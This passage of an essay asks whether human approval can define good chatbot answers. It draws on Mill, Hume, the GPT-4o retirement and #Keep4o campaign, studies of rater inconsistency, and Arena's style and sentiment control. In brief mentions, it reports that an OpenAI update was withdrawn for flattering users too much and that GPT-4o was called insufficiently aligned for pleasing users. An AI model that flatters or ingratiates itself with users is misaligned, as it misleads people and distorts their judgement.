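The authority claim doesn't depend on users being good judges. John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument in *On Liberty* (1859). Each adult has the most at stake in her own life and knows her circumstances in a way that others don't, so other people may advise, warn and plead with her, but they may not compel her for her own good, even when she is mistaken. On this view, a developer should let the woman with the sister have the soothing reply if she wants it, even if the developer thinks, perhaps correctly, that the probing one would do her more good.

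This gives little support to leaderboards, because a vote is a collective choice. If 64 out of 100 people prefer the soothing reply, the ranking puts it first for everyone, including the 36 who wanted the question. Someone who believes that nobody may overrule users about what serves them should object to a majority doing so as much as to a laboratory. Arena can reply that a ranking doesn't force anyone to use a model, since visitors who disagree can keep using the lower-ranked one. That defense works for a website that publishes scores, but not for a developer who trains a single chatbot on the majority's choices and offers it to everyone. The authority claim is an argument for letting people choose among several models, a choice OpenAI took away in August 2025.

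### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days (Wu 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5. The same day, it withdrew GPT-4o and several other older models from its consumer apps, which surprised Willison (2025). Users protested on X under the hashtag #Keep4o, and many wrote as if they were grieving. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

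GPT-4o remained available for six months after its return. In late September 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that ChatGPT might switch models when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics, whichever one the user had selected. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to adjust and preferred its "conversational style and warmth", but that it had since made the newer models warmer and more adjustable, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

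The campaign has continued since. A petition to keep the model available had 23,930 signatures by October 2026, according to ITHome's Chinese article *下架 8 个月，GPT-4o 的拯救行动居然还在继续*. In February about thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's San Francisco offices. In July a coalition asked OpenAI to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, or at least to promise not to delete them. Software developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, but OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for the earliest version, and Digital Matters' blog post *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that the model will leave the interface altogether in January 2027.

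Users' reasons for defending the model roughly match the three claims. Wu collected 61,846 posts with the #keep4o hashtag from 6,270 accounts and used GPT-4o mini to sort them. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its responses, and 29% users' rights or the legitimacy of the decision. A post could have up to two reasons. Of the posts that appealed to rights, 34% gave no other reason, compared with 11% of those that praised its style or responses. Many users therefore objected to the removal without arguing in the same post that GPT-4o was better.

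Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, found the same theme in 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. One user compared OpenAI to a tyrannical parent who takes away a child's plate and says, "No, you don't know what you want. I know what you want!" The language of rights appeared in 28% of posts that mentioned a loss of choice and 15% of other posts. This link is unsurprising because the two ways of talking overlap. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and neither study shows what most ChatGPT users thought.

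Nobody was entitled to tell these users they were wrong about whether GPT-4o felt warmer to them, and OpenAI didn't try. It cited their preference for the model's warmth as the reason for restoring it and for changing its successors. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), which examines complaints that the successors were cold, draws on attachment research to suggest that the campaign was a grief reaction and not a rational assessment of lost capability. That may be true, but if users grieved over losing the model, that is some evidence that it comforted them.

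Other users made claims that evidence could overturn. One wrote that GPT-4o had saved them from anxiety and depression, but people can be wrong about what made them better. Small (2026) reported in *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* that when OpenAI retired the model, the company faced several wrongful-death lawsuits that mentioned it. OpenAI had already withdrawn one update in April 2025 for flattering users too much. Anyone with evidence about GPT-4o's effects on people, inside or outside OpenAI, could therefore say that a user was mistaken about its benefits.

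An OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon offered a different argument. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*, he called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and treated its defenders' passion as a sign of the problem, because the model had pleased people so well that they resisted its retirement. But people would defend a model in much the same terms whether it had manipulated them or served them well, so their devotion can't show which GPT-4o did.

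OpenAI was also appealing to approval when it cited the 0.1% figure, but it measured approval by use instead of protest. The petition *Save GPT-4o* disputed the figure, saying that ChatGPT had for months been switching people to GPT-5, so that they had to change back by hand, and that free users couldn't select GPT-4o at all. If so, the figure reflects how easy the model was to reach as well as how many people wanted it. Even a fair count would show only how many users the retirement affected, and those users might still have been right about what suited them.

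The authority claim doesn't oblige OpenAI to run GPT-4o forever, because withdrawing a product doesn't tell customers that their taste is mistaken. Another petition, *Demand OpenAI Preserve Permanent Access to GPT-4o for Paid Subscribers*, held that the choice of model "should remain with the user", but it based this on what paying customers are owed, which depends on what OpenAI sold them. OpenAI overruled users more clearly when it switched models during conversations. A user had chosen GPT-4o, and OpenAI's system had another model answer because of the topic. OpenAI presented this as a safety measure, and Mill would have allowed some room for it, since he limited his principle to people "in the maturity of their faculties". Someone in an acute crisis may fall outside that limit. To rely on this exception, OpenAI would need to show that its system identifies people in that state and doesn't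 also switch models for everyone who mentions a topic such as a funeral.

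## The case that only some approval counts

Mill's exception for people in crisis matters to anyone who equates quality with approval. If a person's say over her own life can carry less weight at some times than at others, so may her verdict on an answer. Some people therefore take a middle view, agreeing that only human judgement could make one condolence letter better than another but counting only approval given under the right conditions. If they can say which conditions are right, they can call an answer that raters preferred bad without appealing to anything beyond human approval.

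### Hume's good critics

David Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), began with two common beliefs that seem to conflict. One is that nobody's feelings about a poem can be mistaken, because a feeling, unlike an opinion, makes no claim about anything outside itself. The other is that some preferences are ridiculous. Hume thought that ranking John Ogilby, a minor poet and translator, level with Milton was like claiming that a molehill is as high as Tenerife.

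Hume reconciled the two beliefs by looking at the people who judge. A poem has qualities that tend to please human beings, but a reader may be in no state to respond to them, just as a man with a fever is in no state to judge flavours. Hume named five marks of a good critic. She has the good sense to follow how the parts of a work fit together and whether it achieves its purpose. She has the delicacy to notice small ingredients. She has practice with that kind of work, and has compared many examples, including the best. She is also free of prejudice, which for Hume included putting herself in the position of the audience the writer was addressing. The standard of taste is the "joint verdict" of such critics, who he thought were rare.

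Few Arena votes meet these conditions. Voters can compare the two answers with each other, but not with the best of their kind. Hume also wanted critics to read a work more than once, because a first reading involves "a flutter or hurry of thought" and because florid writing can please at first but soon grow tiresome. He was distinguishing immediate from considered approval. A follower of Hume could discount a vote for headings and compliments on these grounds while accepting that the voter enjoyed them.

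Hume illustrated delicacy of taste with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste wine from a cask. Both call it good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong. The key shows that the kinsmen noticed something the others missed, but it doesn't show that a hint of leather makes wine worse. For that, Hume relied on general observations about what has pleased people in many countries and ages. He thought one could refute a bad critic by getting him to accept a principle in other cases and then showing that it applies to this one. A researcher could try the same with a rater who complains about padding in nine answers but votes for a padded tenth.

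One objection is that Hume's account is circular, since he identifies good works by the verdicts of good critics and good critics partly by their familiarity with good works. Hume replied that whether someone has good sense or is free of prejudice is a question of fact, which people can argue about with evidence. This reply works less well for comparison, because someone has to decide which works are best before a critic can know them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics*, some critics also find it contradictory to hold that value comes from feeling and that some people's feelings are better than others. Philippa Foot pressed this objection in 1966 against Hume's parallel account of morality. Hume can answer that a good critic's feelings are better because she has them from an informed and impartial point of view that other people could share, and that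 he never called them true.

Hume expected even good critics to disagree sometimes. He thought a reader might love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty without being wrong at any age. When neither side has a defect to correct, he wrote, people look in vain for a standard to settle the matter. On this account, some votes between two well-written replies reflect differences of temperament, which would remain even if raters were more careful.

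### A better-informed version of the same person

The woman who joked about her sister's job might ask why a panel of Hume's critics, who are other people, should decide what helps her. The philosopher Peter Railton offered an alternative in two 1986 papers, *Moral Realism* and *Facts and Values*, in which the judge is a better-informed version of the person herself. His example is Lonnie, a traveller with an upset stomach who craves milk but doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A version of Lonnie who knew all the facts and made no errors of reasoning would want the real Lonnie to want clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for him. Philosophers call this an ideal-adviser account. Considered approval applies the same idea on a smaller scale.

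David Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, doubted that anyone could be so well informed. To compare different lives fairly, the adviser would have to know what each is like from the inside. If she experienced them one after another, the earlier ones would affect how she experienced the later ones. If she forgot each before starting the next, she could not compare them. Connie Rosati raised a different problem in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). A person's character affects which facts move her, and learning everything would probably change her character. The adviser might then be so unlike the real woman that the woman would have no particular reason to accept her advice.

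Railton's wording partly answers Rosati's objection, because he asks what the adviser would want for the real person in her actual circumstances rather than for the adviser. People who run preference comparisons can also settle for much less than full information, perhaps by telling a rater which claims in an answer are false or letting her sleep on it. But then they have to decide when a rater knows enough. The woman might favour the probing reply once she hears about the uncle, and the soothing one after six months of silence. She is informed, attentive and reflective both times, so those criteria alone don't determine which verdict counts.

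### Approving for the wrong reason

Even a well-informed person can approve of something for a reason that has nothing to do with its merits. Philosophers who defend fitting-attitude accounts therefore look at the reasons for approval. They hold that to be good is to merit approval, much as to be admirable is to merit admiration. In *The Strike of the Demon* (2004), Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen discuss a demon who will punish people unless they admire him. His threat gives them an excellent reason to admire him, but it doesn't make him admirable. Philosophers call this the wrong-kind-of-reason problem, and they disagree about how to define the right kind without already assuming what makes something good.

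Flattery raises a similar difficulty. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he can deduct his home office from his taxes, and he approves of the reply because it calls his question perceptive. His pleasure is real, but he would get the same pleasure from a reply that praised him and got the tax rules wrong, so a researcher can learn little from his vote about how well the reply answers his question. The researcher could check by keeping the compliment and replacing the tax advice with something false. If the man still approves after learning that the advice is false, his approval didn't depend on the advice.

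The distinction is harder to apply in the case of the sister, because the woman's message expresses a wish for both consolation and advice. If she mainly wants consolation, "it made me feel better" is the right kind of reason to approve of a reply, because the reply is meant to console her. If she mainly wants to know what to do, feeling better is closer to enjoying a compliment. Hume noticed that judging a work involves knowing its purpose, since history aims to instruct and poetry to please.

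Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson argue in *The Moralistic Fallacy* (2000) that a cruel joke may be wrong to laugh at and still be funny, so an objection to laughing doesn't show that the joke isn't funny. By the same reasoning, critics who think the soothing reply will harm the woman may be right that a chatbot shouldn't send it, but they haven't shown that it fails to comfort her.

### Judging an assistant by its role

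In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose judging an AI system by standards that fit its social role. They criticise what they call the preferentist view, which assumes that people's choices roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, and that acting rationally means maximising expected utility, where utility is a numerical measure of how much someone prefers each outcome. Preferentists conclude that an AI system should satisfy its user's preferences, or the combined preferences of many users. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so preferences are not basic. They would judge a general-purpose assistant by standards for a good assistant that the people affected negotiate and agree on.

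Part of their argument concerns the formula that connects choices to preferences. Researchers often assume that people choose noisily, and more often choose what they value more. For the two replies about the sister, that assumption becomes:

P(choose soothing) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (U_soothing − U_question)))

U is how much the chooser values each reply, and β is how reliably her choices follow her values. With β set to 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. If 64% of people choose the soothing reply, the gap in value is 0.58 when β is 1, 0.29 when β is 2, and −0.58 when β is −1. A negative β would mean that people tend to choose the reply they value less. Nobody believes that in general, but it fits the votes exactly as well as the other readings. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that even a preference for simpler explanations can't rule out such readings.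 A researcher therefore has to assume something about how well people choose in order to infer what they value from their votes. The middle view makes that assumption explicit by listing the conditions under which people choose well.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also criticise developers for confusing an overall preference with a judgement about a specific norm. A rater might prefer the soothing reply overall and still agree that a good adviser would have asked about the sister. Asking raters "Which reply would a good adviser give?" would collect that second judgement directly. But a good friend, a good counsellor and a good secretary would answer the woman differently, and calling the chatbot an assistant doesn't settle which of them it should resemble. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their paper as a broad review and research agenda, and don't claim that its arguments are decisive.

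### Whether the rater had a preference at all

Philosophers who specify ideal conditions usually assume that the person has some attitude that the conditions would reveal. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, question that assumption about the ratings that developers use in preference training. They sort ratings into four types:

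- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no view and replies because the task requires it. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that many people's answers to the same political question, asked at different times, were only weakly related.
- A constructed preference is one that a person assembles on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. People choose differently when they read "90% survival rate" and "10% mortality rate", although the two phrases describe the same risk.
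- A measurement artefact comes from the procedure, as when a rater misreads the task.
- A genuine preference stays fairly stable over time and across wordings, and it helps predict what the person does.

One rating can't show which type it belongs to, so Ghafouri and colleagues propose showing the rater the same item later, rewording it, or swapping the order of two answers. A researcher can also check whether the rater takes a consistent position across several questions about the same value. If ratings change when only time has passed, the rater may have no attitude. If they change with the wording, she may be constructing a preference, and if they change with the order, she may be choosing carelessly. These checks can't detect that one rater always takes "helpful" to mean informative while another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive, since both are consistent.

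Ghafouri and colleagues tried the approach on PRISM, an existing collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers. They found 44 cases in which one person had rated the same exchange at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One rater gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

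Those proportions describe only inconsistent cases, so they don't show that most ratings are non-attitudes. The classification also depended on the researchers' judgement. They called the greeting a non-attitude because they could think of no preference that would explain the scores, but the rater might have been scoring the greeting relative to the previous answer, or might have become tired of it. The rate of inconsistency also depends on which pairs are counted. The main text reports 20% for PRISM's closely matching pairs, while an appendix that draws on a much larger pool reports 55%.

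### What the consistency filter removes

The second dataset was *PluriHarms*, for which Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximally harmful). They chose requests ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, with most in the disputed middle. Ghafouri and colleagues reported that removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests and moved mean ratings by about 13 points.

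The PluriHarms raters never saw the same request twice, so the researchers couldn't filter raters by their consistency on repeated requests. Instead, they grouped the requests by theme, such as child harm or privacy, and measured the variance of each rater's scores within a theme. They divided this by the variance expected from the same number of that rater's scores drawn at random. A ratio near 1 means knowing the theme doesn't help predict the rater's scores, and a ratio near 0 means the rater scores everything in a theme alike. The researchers then split the raters at the median ratio. To imitate the small panels that developers often use, they repeatedly drew five raters for each request and labeled the request harmful if at least three rated it above 50.

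The more consistent half of the raters gave scores 13.19 points higher on average than the less consistent half. If the halves are equal in size, dropping the less consistent one raises the overall mean by only about 6.6 points. The 18.6% is also hard to trace. In the appendix, panels from the consistent half reversed the verdict on 17 requests and panels from the inconsistent half reversed it on 11. The figure may come from adding these, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%. If so, filtering out the inconsistent raters changed 17 verdicts, or 11%. Any change to the panel will also sometimes flip verdicts on borderline requests, so the fair comparison is with dropping half the raters at random.

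The filter may also penalise some raters for the delicacy that Hume wanted in a critic, because the requests in PluriHarms vary in harm by design. Suppose one rater reads five requests about children, judges that they range from a worried parent's question to a predator's, and scores them 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80. If her scores vary that much on other themes too, her ratio is about 1, and the filter treats her judgements as close to random. Another rater gives 90 to anything that mentions children and 10 to anything about office records. His ratio is close to 0, although he hasn't distinguished the parent from the predator.

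A critic can also draw on Li and colleagues, who treat disagreement between raters as information. Raters who had met more abuse online tended to rate requests as more harmful, while more educated, male or liberal raters tended to rate them as less harmful. But raters' demographic and psychological traits explained only about 2% of the variation in scores, or 7% when Li and colleagues allowed the traits to interact. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that such traits hardly predicted who was inconsistent, so their filter doesn't seem to single out a demographic group, but it does disproportionately remove more permissive raters. That would be an improvement if the strict raters were right, but the ratings don't show that they were, and Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering produces a better reward model.

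The objection is weaker against a filter that actually repeats items. A person who scores the same greeting 10 and 100 can't be drawing a fine distinction between two texts. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add about $250 to a $5,000 rating budget. A developer could then see which people contradict themselves, instead of guessing from the spread of their scores, and give them less weight. But even a sincere preference can vary from day to day. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A over B 75% of the time may have a weak preference worth learning from, and removing everyone who wavers would leave a panel of people with strong opinions.

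### Tests from economics

Economists' tests for answers that nobody can check offer another way to judge approval. In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Daniel Alexander and Catherine Kling tried these tests on six language models. They took a published survey in which American households voted on taxes to improve water quality, and asked each model to vote as an adviser to a family of four. They chose this role because a person who would pay less for more clean water may have odd values or be confused, but an adviser who recommends doing so has made a mistake.

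The models performed differently on the tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 of its first-round runs, even to a tax of $3,000 a year on a household earning $75,000, while Claude Sonnet 5 never voted yes at that price. The scope test checks whether people value more of a good thing at least as highly as less of it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o failed it in five of eight comparisons, because they valued cleaning a whole region less than cleaning the local watershed inside it. To test convergence, Alexander and Kling asked for the highest acceptable tax instead of a yes or no. Haiku's typical answers ranged from $575 to $1,650, even for a household with a higher income, although it had accepted $3,000 every time when voting.

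The table shows how a researcher might put the same tests to people who rate chatbot answers.

| Test | Question for the models | Question for human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Is a larger clean-up worth at least as much as a smaller one that it includes? | Does support for a reply change as the situation becomes more serious? |
| Convergence | Do a yes-or-no vote and an open question about the tax agree? | Do a choice between two replies and separate ratings favour the same reply? |
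| Repetition | Do ten separate runs give the same vote? | Does the same person give the same verdict a week later? |
| Incentive to answer truthfully | Not tested | Does anything reward the rater for a careless or insincere verdict? |

Scope and convergence carry over easily to people. Repetition is harder because a person, unlike a model started afresh, may remember her last answer and repeat it to seem consistent. Incentives matter more for people than for models, since the economists' idea assumes a respondent with something at stake. A crowdworker paid per comparison earns more by skimming, and an Arena voter who recognises a favourite model's style can vote for it out of loyalty. Economists also ask whether respondents believe their answers will have consequences. A rater may take more care if she knows someone will receive the reply she chooses.

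To apply the scope test to the quarrel, a researcher could write three versions of the woman's message. In the first, she teased her sister about the uniform for her new job. In the second, she told the whole table that her sister had lost her old job. In the third, she carried on after her sister began to cry. Most people would agree that the soothing reply, which tells her it was only a joke, becomes less appropriate with each version. If 64% of raters choose it every time, they are probably responding to its tone and ignoring what she did. The researcher could also ask raters which reply they would send to a friend who had written the message. Raters could then no longer defend an unchanging choice as personal taste.

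To test for convergence, the researcher could ask the same raters to choose between the replies, later to score each one out of ten, and later still to write what they would say to the woman themselves. Suppose the soothing reply wins the direct choice, but most of the raters' own replies ask how the sister felt. The raters may have formed their preference in the direct choice from the contrast between the two tones. Or they may think a chatbot should offer comfort while a friend should ask a question. The test would show the disagreement, but the researcher would have to interview some of the raters to explain it.

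Passing these tests wouldn't prove that the raters are right. Alexander and Kling warn that their tests check whether answers are coherent, not whether they are correct, and that a model could pass by applying a rule of thumb, such as a fixed share of income. The two newest models passed every scored test of whether their answers changed as theory predicts, yet their valuations averaged about four and six times those of the people surveyed. Likewise, raters who always side with the writer unless somebody cries might pass the scope test and still give most people poor advice.

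### Who sets the conditions

Anyone who decides which approval counts can choose conditions that favour their own taste, and may do so without noticing. Hume thought it absurd to rank John Bunyan level with the essayist Joseph Addison. He also held that lasting admiration is better evidence of merit than fashion. Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress* still has many readers, while Addison has few outside universities, so Hume's example was a poor one by his own test. Nor was he neutral about what counts as prejudice. He told critics to make allowances for ancient customs, such as princesses fetching water, but he counted the cruelty of Homer's heroes as a flaw in the poems because it offended his morals. Another critic could draw the line between custom and morals somewhere else.

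The same thing can happen in a dataset. To test whether wording affected the PluriHarms ratings, a researcher working with Ghafouri decided which pairs of requests meant the same thing. One pair asked, in different technical terms, how to push a nuclear reactor past its safety limits. One rater gave the two versions 100 and 0, while the averages across all raters were 80 and 65. Many raters apparently saw a difference that the researcher didn't, and it isn't obvious that they were wrong. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have everyone affected negotiate the standards, which spreads the power to set them more widely, but somebody still has to decide who counts as affected and what happens when they can't agree.

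A researcher can limit the problem by fixing the conditions before seeing which answer those conditions favour, much as Alexander and Kling recorded some of their predictions before running the second round of their survey. She can also prefer conditions that don't mention the qualities in dispute. "Has read both replies to the end" is a fair requirement for judging the replies about the sister, while "values honesty above comfort" decides the result in advance. Many conditions fall between these two, including some that seem neutral. Hume would have approved of a second reading, but collecting verdicts only the next day would tend to favour the reply that asked about the woman's sister, perhaps without the researcher intending it. The soothing reply was meant to help her at eleven at night, and by morning she may no longer need it.

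## Can style be subtracted from a preference score?

Arena's style control keeps the existing votes but changes how they are converted into scores, so that a model gets less credit for a win if its answer was longer or more heavily formatted than its rival's. This would be an obvious improvement if length and formatting only added error to the scores. Whether they do depends on why voters choose longer answers, and a vote doesn't include the reason.

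### Adding style to the formula

Arena's researchers introduced style control in August 2024, when the site still belonged to a research group called LMSYS. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* describes how they added four terms to the Bradley–Terry formula, one for length and one each for the numbers of headers, list items and bold passages. With only the length term, the formula is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + γ × d))

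The term d is how much longer A's answer is than B's, and γ (gamma) is the weight of length in voters' choices. Each other feature adds its own γ × d. The researchers fit the scores and the weights together, choosing the values that best predict all the votes.

Arena calculates d by dividing the difference between the two answers' lengths by their sum. Length is counted in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 20/1,020, or 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 20/60, or 0.33. Arena then normalises the result. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied Arena's method to votes they had collected themselves and standardised each difference across all battles, so one unit of d is one standard deviation, a typical gap between two answers.

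In Arena's 2024 votes, the weights were 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold. These weights imply that, between two equally strong models, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win 56% of votes, while an answer with one standard deviation more list items would win only 51%.

Suppose model A wins 64% of its battles against model B, a lead of 0.58 in log-odds, and its answers are one standard deviation longer. Subtracting 0.249 for length leaves a lead of about 0.33, or a 58% win rate. If A also leads by one standard deviation in lists, headers and bold, its lead falls to 0.25 and its expected win rate to 56%.

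Researchers can estimate the weight of length because the gap in length varies from battle to battle. Suppose model A wins 64% of votes when its answer is one standard deviation longer than model B's, 58% when the two are equally long, and 52% when B's is one standard deviation longer. Each step changes A's log-odds of winning by about 0.25, which is the weight of length. Style control reports A's strength at equal length, which here corresponds to the 58% win rate.

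The method came from an earlier correction for AI judges. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a language model compares a chatbot's answers with those of a reference model. Such judges tend to favour long answers, so Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues added length to a regression on the judge's verdicts in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024). They divided the difference in tokens by its standard deviation and applied tanh, a function that levels off near 1, so that a huge gap counts little more than a large one. A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts the same whether the two answers are short or long, whereas in Arena's version it counts 17 times as much between answers of 20 and 40 tokens as between answers of 500 and 520. The two versions make different assumptions about how readers notice length.

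Dubois and colleagues also had an easier case for calling length a bias. An AI judge stands in for human judges, so a researcher can check whether it favours long answers more than people do. Arena's voters are the people whose preferences are being measured, so the same check isn't available for their votes.

### How the rankings moved

LMSYS began by asking why GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked surprisingly high and why Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many users' experience suggested. Controlling for style reduced both discrepancies. GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Grok-2-mini, a small xAI model that had tied with GPT-4o mini for 6th, fell to 18th. The top model, a version of GPT-4o, stayed first.

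The weights depend on which features the researchers include.

| Features in the formula | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Long answers tend to contain more lists, so when the formula leaves out length, the list term includes part of length's effect. The rankings show the same overlap. Grok-2-mini fell to 15th when LMSYS controlled for length alone, and also when LMSYS controlled for formatting alone. Controlling for both lowered it only three more places, to 18th.

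The new ranking was closer to what many users already believed, but that is weak support for it. Those users also formed their opinion of Claude by reading its answers, and some may prefer short ones.

### Subtracting tone

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emotional tone. The researchers used one of Google's Gemini models to sort replies into five tones, from very negative to very positive, and counted emojis. Very positive replies beat neutral ones in 64% of battles and negative ones in 78%. When the researchers added tone and emojis to the formula, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had tuned for conversation fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7, which wrote more soberly, rose.

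The 64% is a raw win rate, not adjusted for length or for which models wrote the replies, so tone may explain only part of it. A reply with a negative tone can also contain mistakes. In LMArena's example of a negative reply, the chatbot lectures the user about an unnecessary word and then gets a riddle wrong. In the riddle, Sally has three brothers, who each have two sisters, and the chatbot concludes that Sally has seven sisters instead of one. A voter who knew the answer had good reason to reject that reply, whatever its tone.

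Very negative replies did better than the general pattern would suggest, beating negative ones 65% of the time and neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena thinks this is probably because some users type requests such as "Roast me" and prefer a chatbot that joins in. It didn't report win rates for these requests separately, but the explanation is plausible, because a chatbot that answers "Roast me" with gentle encouragement hasn't done what the user asked.

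Sentiment control can't distinguish harshness the user asked for from harshness they didn't, because the researchers told Gemini to ignore the user's message when labeling tone. The formula also gave each tone the same weight for every kind of request. The weight for a very negative tone was close to zero (−0.003), possibly because insults win votes on some requests and lose them on others.

### What Arena corrects for now

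Style control has been the default view of Arena's text leaderboard since May 2025, according to Huang and colleagues. LMArena had planned to add sentiment control to every category, but Huang and colleagues, who modelled their ranking on Arena's, list only the four features from 2024, so tone doesn't seem to have become part of the default. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. Its FAQ explains the method only by noting that Bradley–Terry easily takes additional features into account.

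Arena doesn't apply the style correction by default on every leaderboard. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, in August 2025 it made the uncorrected formula the default for models that search the web, because style affected votes differently there and it wanted to study how.

In May 2026, Arena added two more terms, for votes it had begun to collect in the middle of ordinary chats. One corrects for voters' tendency to favour the answer on the left. The other corrects for the advantage a model gains when a model by the same company wrote an earlier part of the conversation. Hardly anyone would object to removing a bias towards the left-hand answer, but people do disagree about whether to subtract length, which Arena does with the same method.

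Other sites have adopted style control and added more features to it. *MedArena* (2026), which collects votes from clinicians, adds a term for whether an answer contains citations and aims to separate "superficial attributes" from "core informational quality". But a doctor can use a citation to check a dose, so a vote for an answer with citations may be a vote for its information. *VisionArena* (2024), which ranks models that answer questions about images, adds a term for how specific an answer is. It also found that style strongly affected votes on image captions, and suggested that users fall back on style when both descriptions are reasonable. But if both captions are accurate and complete, it's hard to see what else users should base their choice on.

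### Three reasons a longer answer might win

The win rates of 64%, 58% and 52% in the earlier example could come about in at least three ways.

| Why the longer answer wins | Example | Effect of subtracting length |
|---|---|---|
| Voters mistake length for effort or knowledge | Asked whether 91 is prime, a chatbot answers no and adds two paragraphs on the history of prime numbers | Removes an error |
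| Something that voters value also makes the answer longer | The chatbot answers no and shows that 91 is 7 × 13 | Takes away credit for the explanation |
| The user wants a long answer | A parent asks for a bedtime story that will last until the child is asleep | Takes away credit for following the request |

The same votes would give the same weight in all three cases, and Arena would subtract the same 0.249. Subtracting it makes the score more accurate only in the first case.

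Statisticians distinguish between confounders and mediators. A confounder influences both the suspected cause and the outcome. Coffee drinkers may have more lung cancer because more of them smoke, so a researcher studying coffee should adjust for smoking. A mediator lies on the path from cause to outcome. If exercise lowers blood pressure partly by reducing weight, a researcher who adjusts for weight will underestimate the benefit of exercise.

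In an ordinary Arena battle, the site picks the models at random before they write their answers. The length of an answer can't influence which model is picked, so statisticians would call length a mediator between the model and the vote. Test designers would call it a confound only if it isn't part of what the score is supposed to measure. Without style control, the score estimates the model's whole effect on votes. Style control is meant to remove any part of that effect that works through length.

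Random selection of models makes the uncorrected score a trustworthy measure of which model people choose, but it doesn't do the same for the estimated effect of length on votes, because lengths aren't assigned at random. A model may write more when a question needs careful reasoning, and voters may reward the reasoning rather than the length. LMSYS acknowledged this problem, noting that a chatbot's step-by-step reasoning may make its answer both longer and better. It also wrote that the definition of a confounder is to some extent "up to our interpretation".

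*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) states the aim of style control as a question: "What would the preference be if everyone has the same style?" Two answers can be made the same length in more than one way. If the longer answer contains a proof, an editor could cut the proof or pad the shorter answer with filler. Voters would probably be closely divided in the first case and clearly prefer the answer with the proof in the second, but the formula gives the same figure for both.

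### Checking the corrected rankings

If style control removed only bias, the corrected ranking should agree better with independent tests of ability. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) tested this on 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site that works like Arena and applies style control by default. The researchers measured formatting and length, as well as readability, sentence structure and variety of vocabulary. They compared three versions of the ranking with benchmarks whose scores don't depend on votes. The table shows the Spearman correlations (1 means the same order) for the three benchmarks that agreed most closely with the rankings.

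| Benchmark | Models compared | No correction | Formatting subtracted | All features subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad average | 38 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 32 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| FrontierMath, advanced mathematics | 13 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.53 |

Subtracting formatting slightly lowered the agreement on all seven benchmarks that Zilinskas and colleagues used, and subtracting everything lowered it on six. Each drop could be chance, so the results don't establish that the correction made the ranking worse, but they give no sign that it helped. The correction may remove some quality along with any bias. The benchmarks also test mathematics, science and programming more than everyday chatbot requests.

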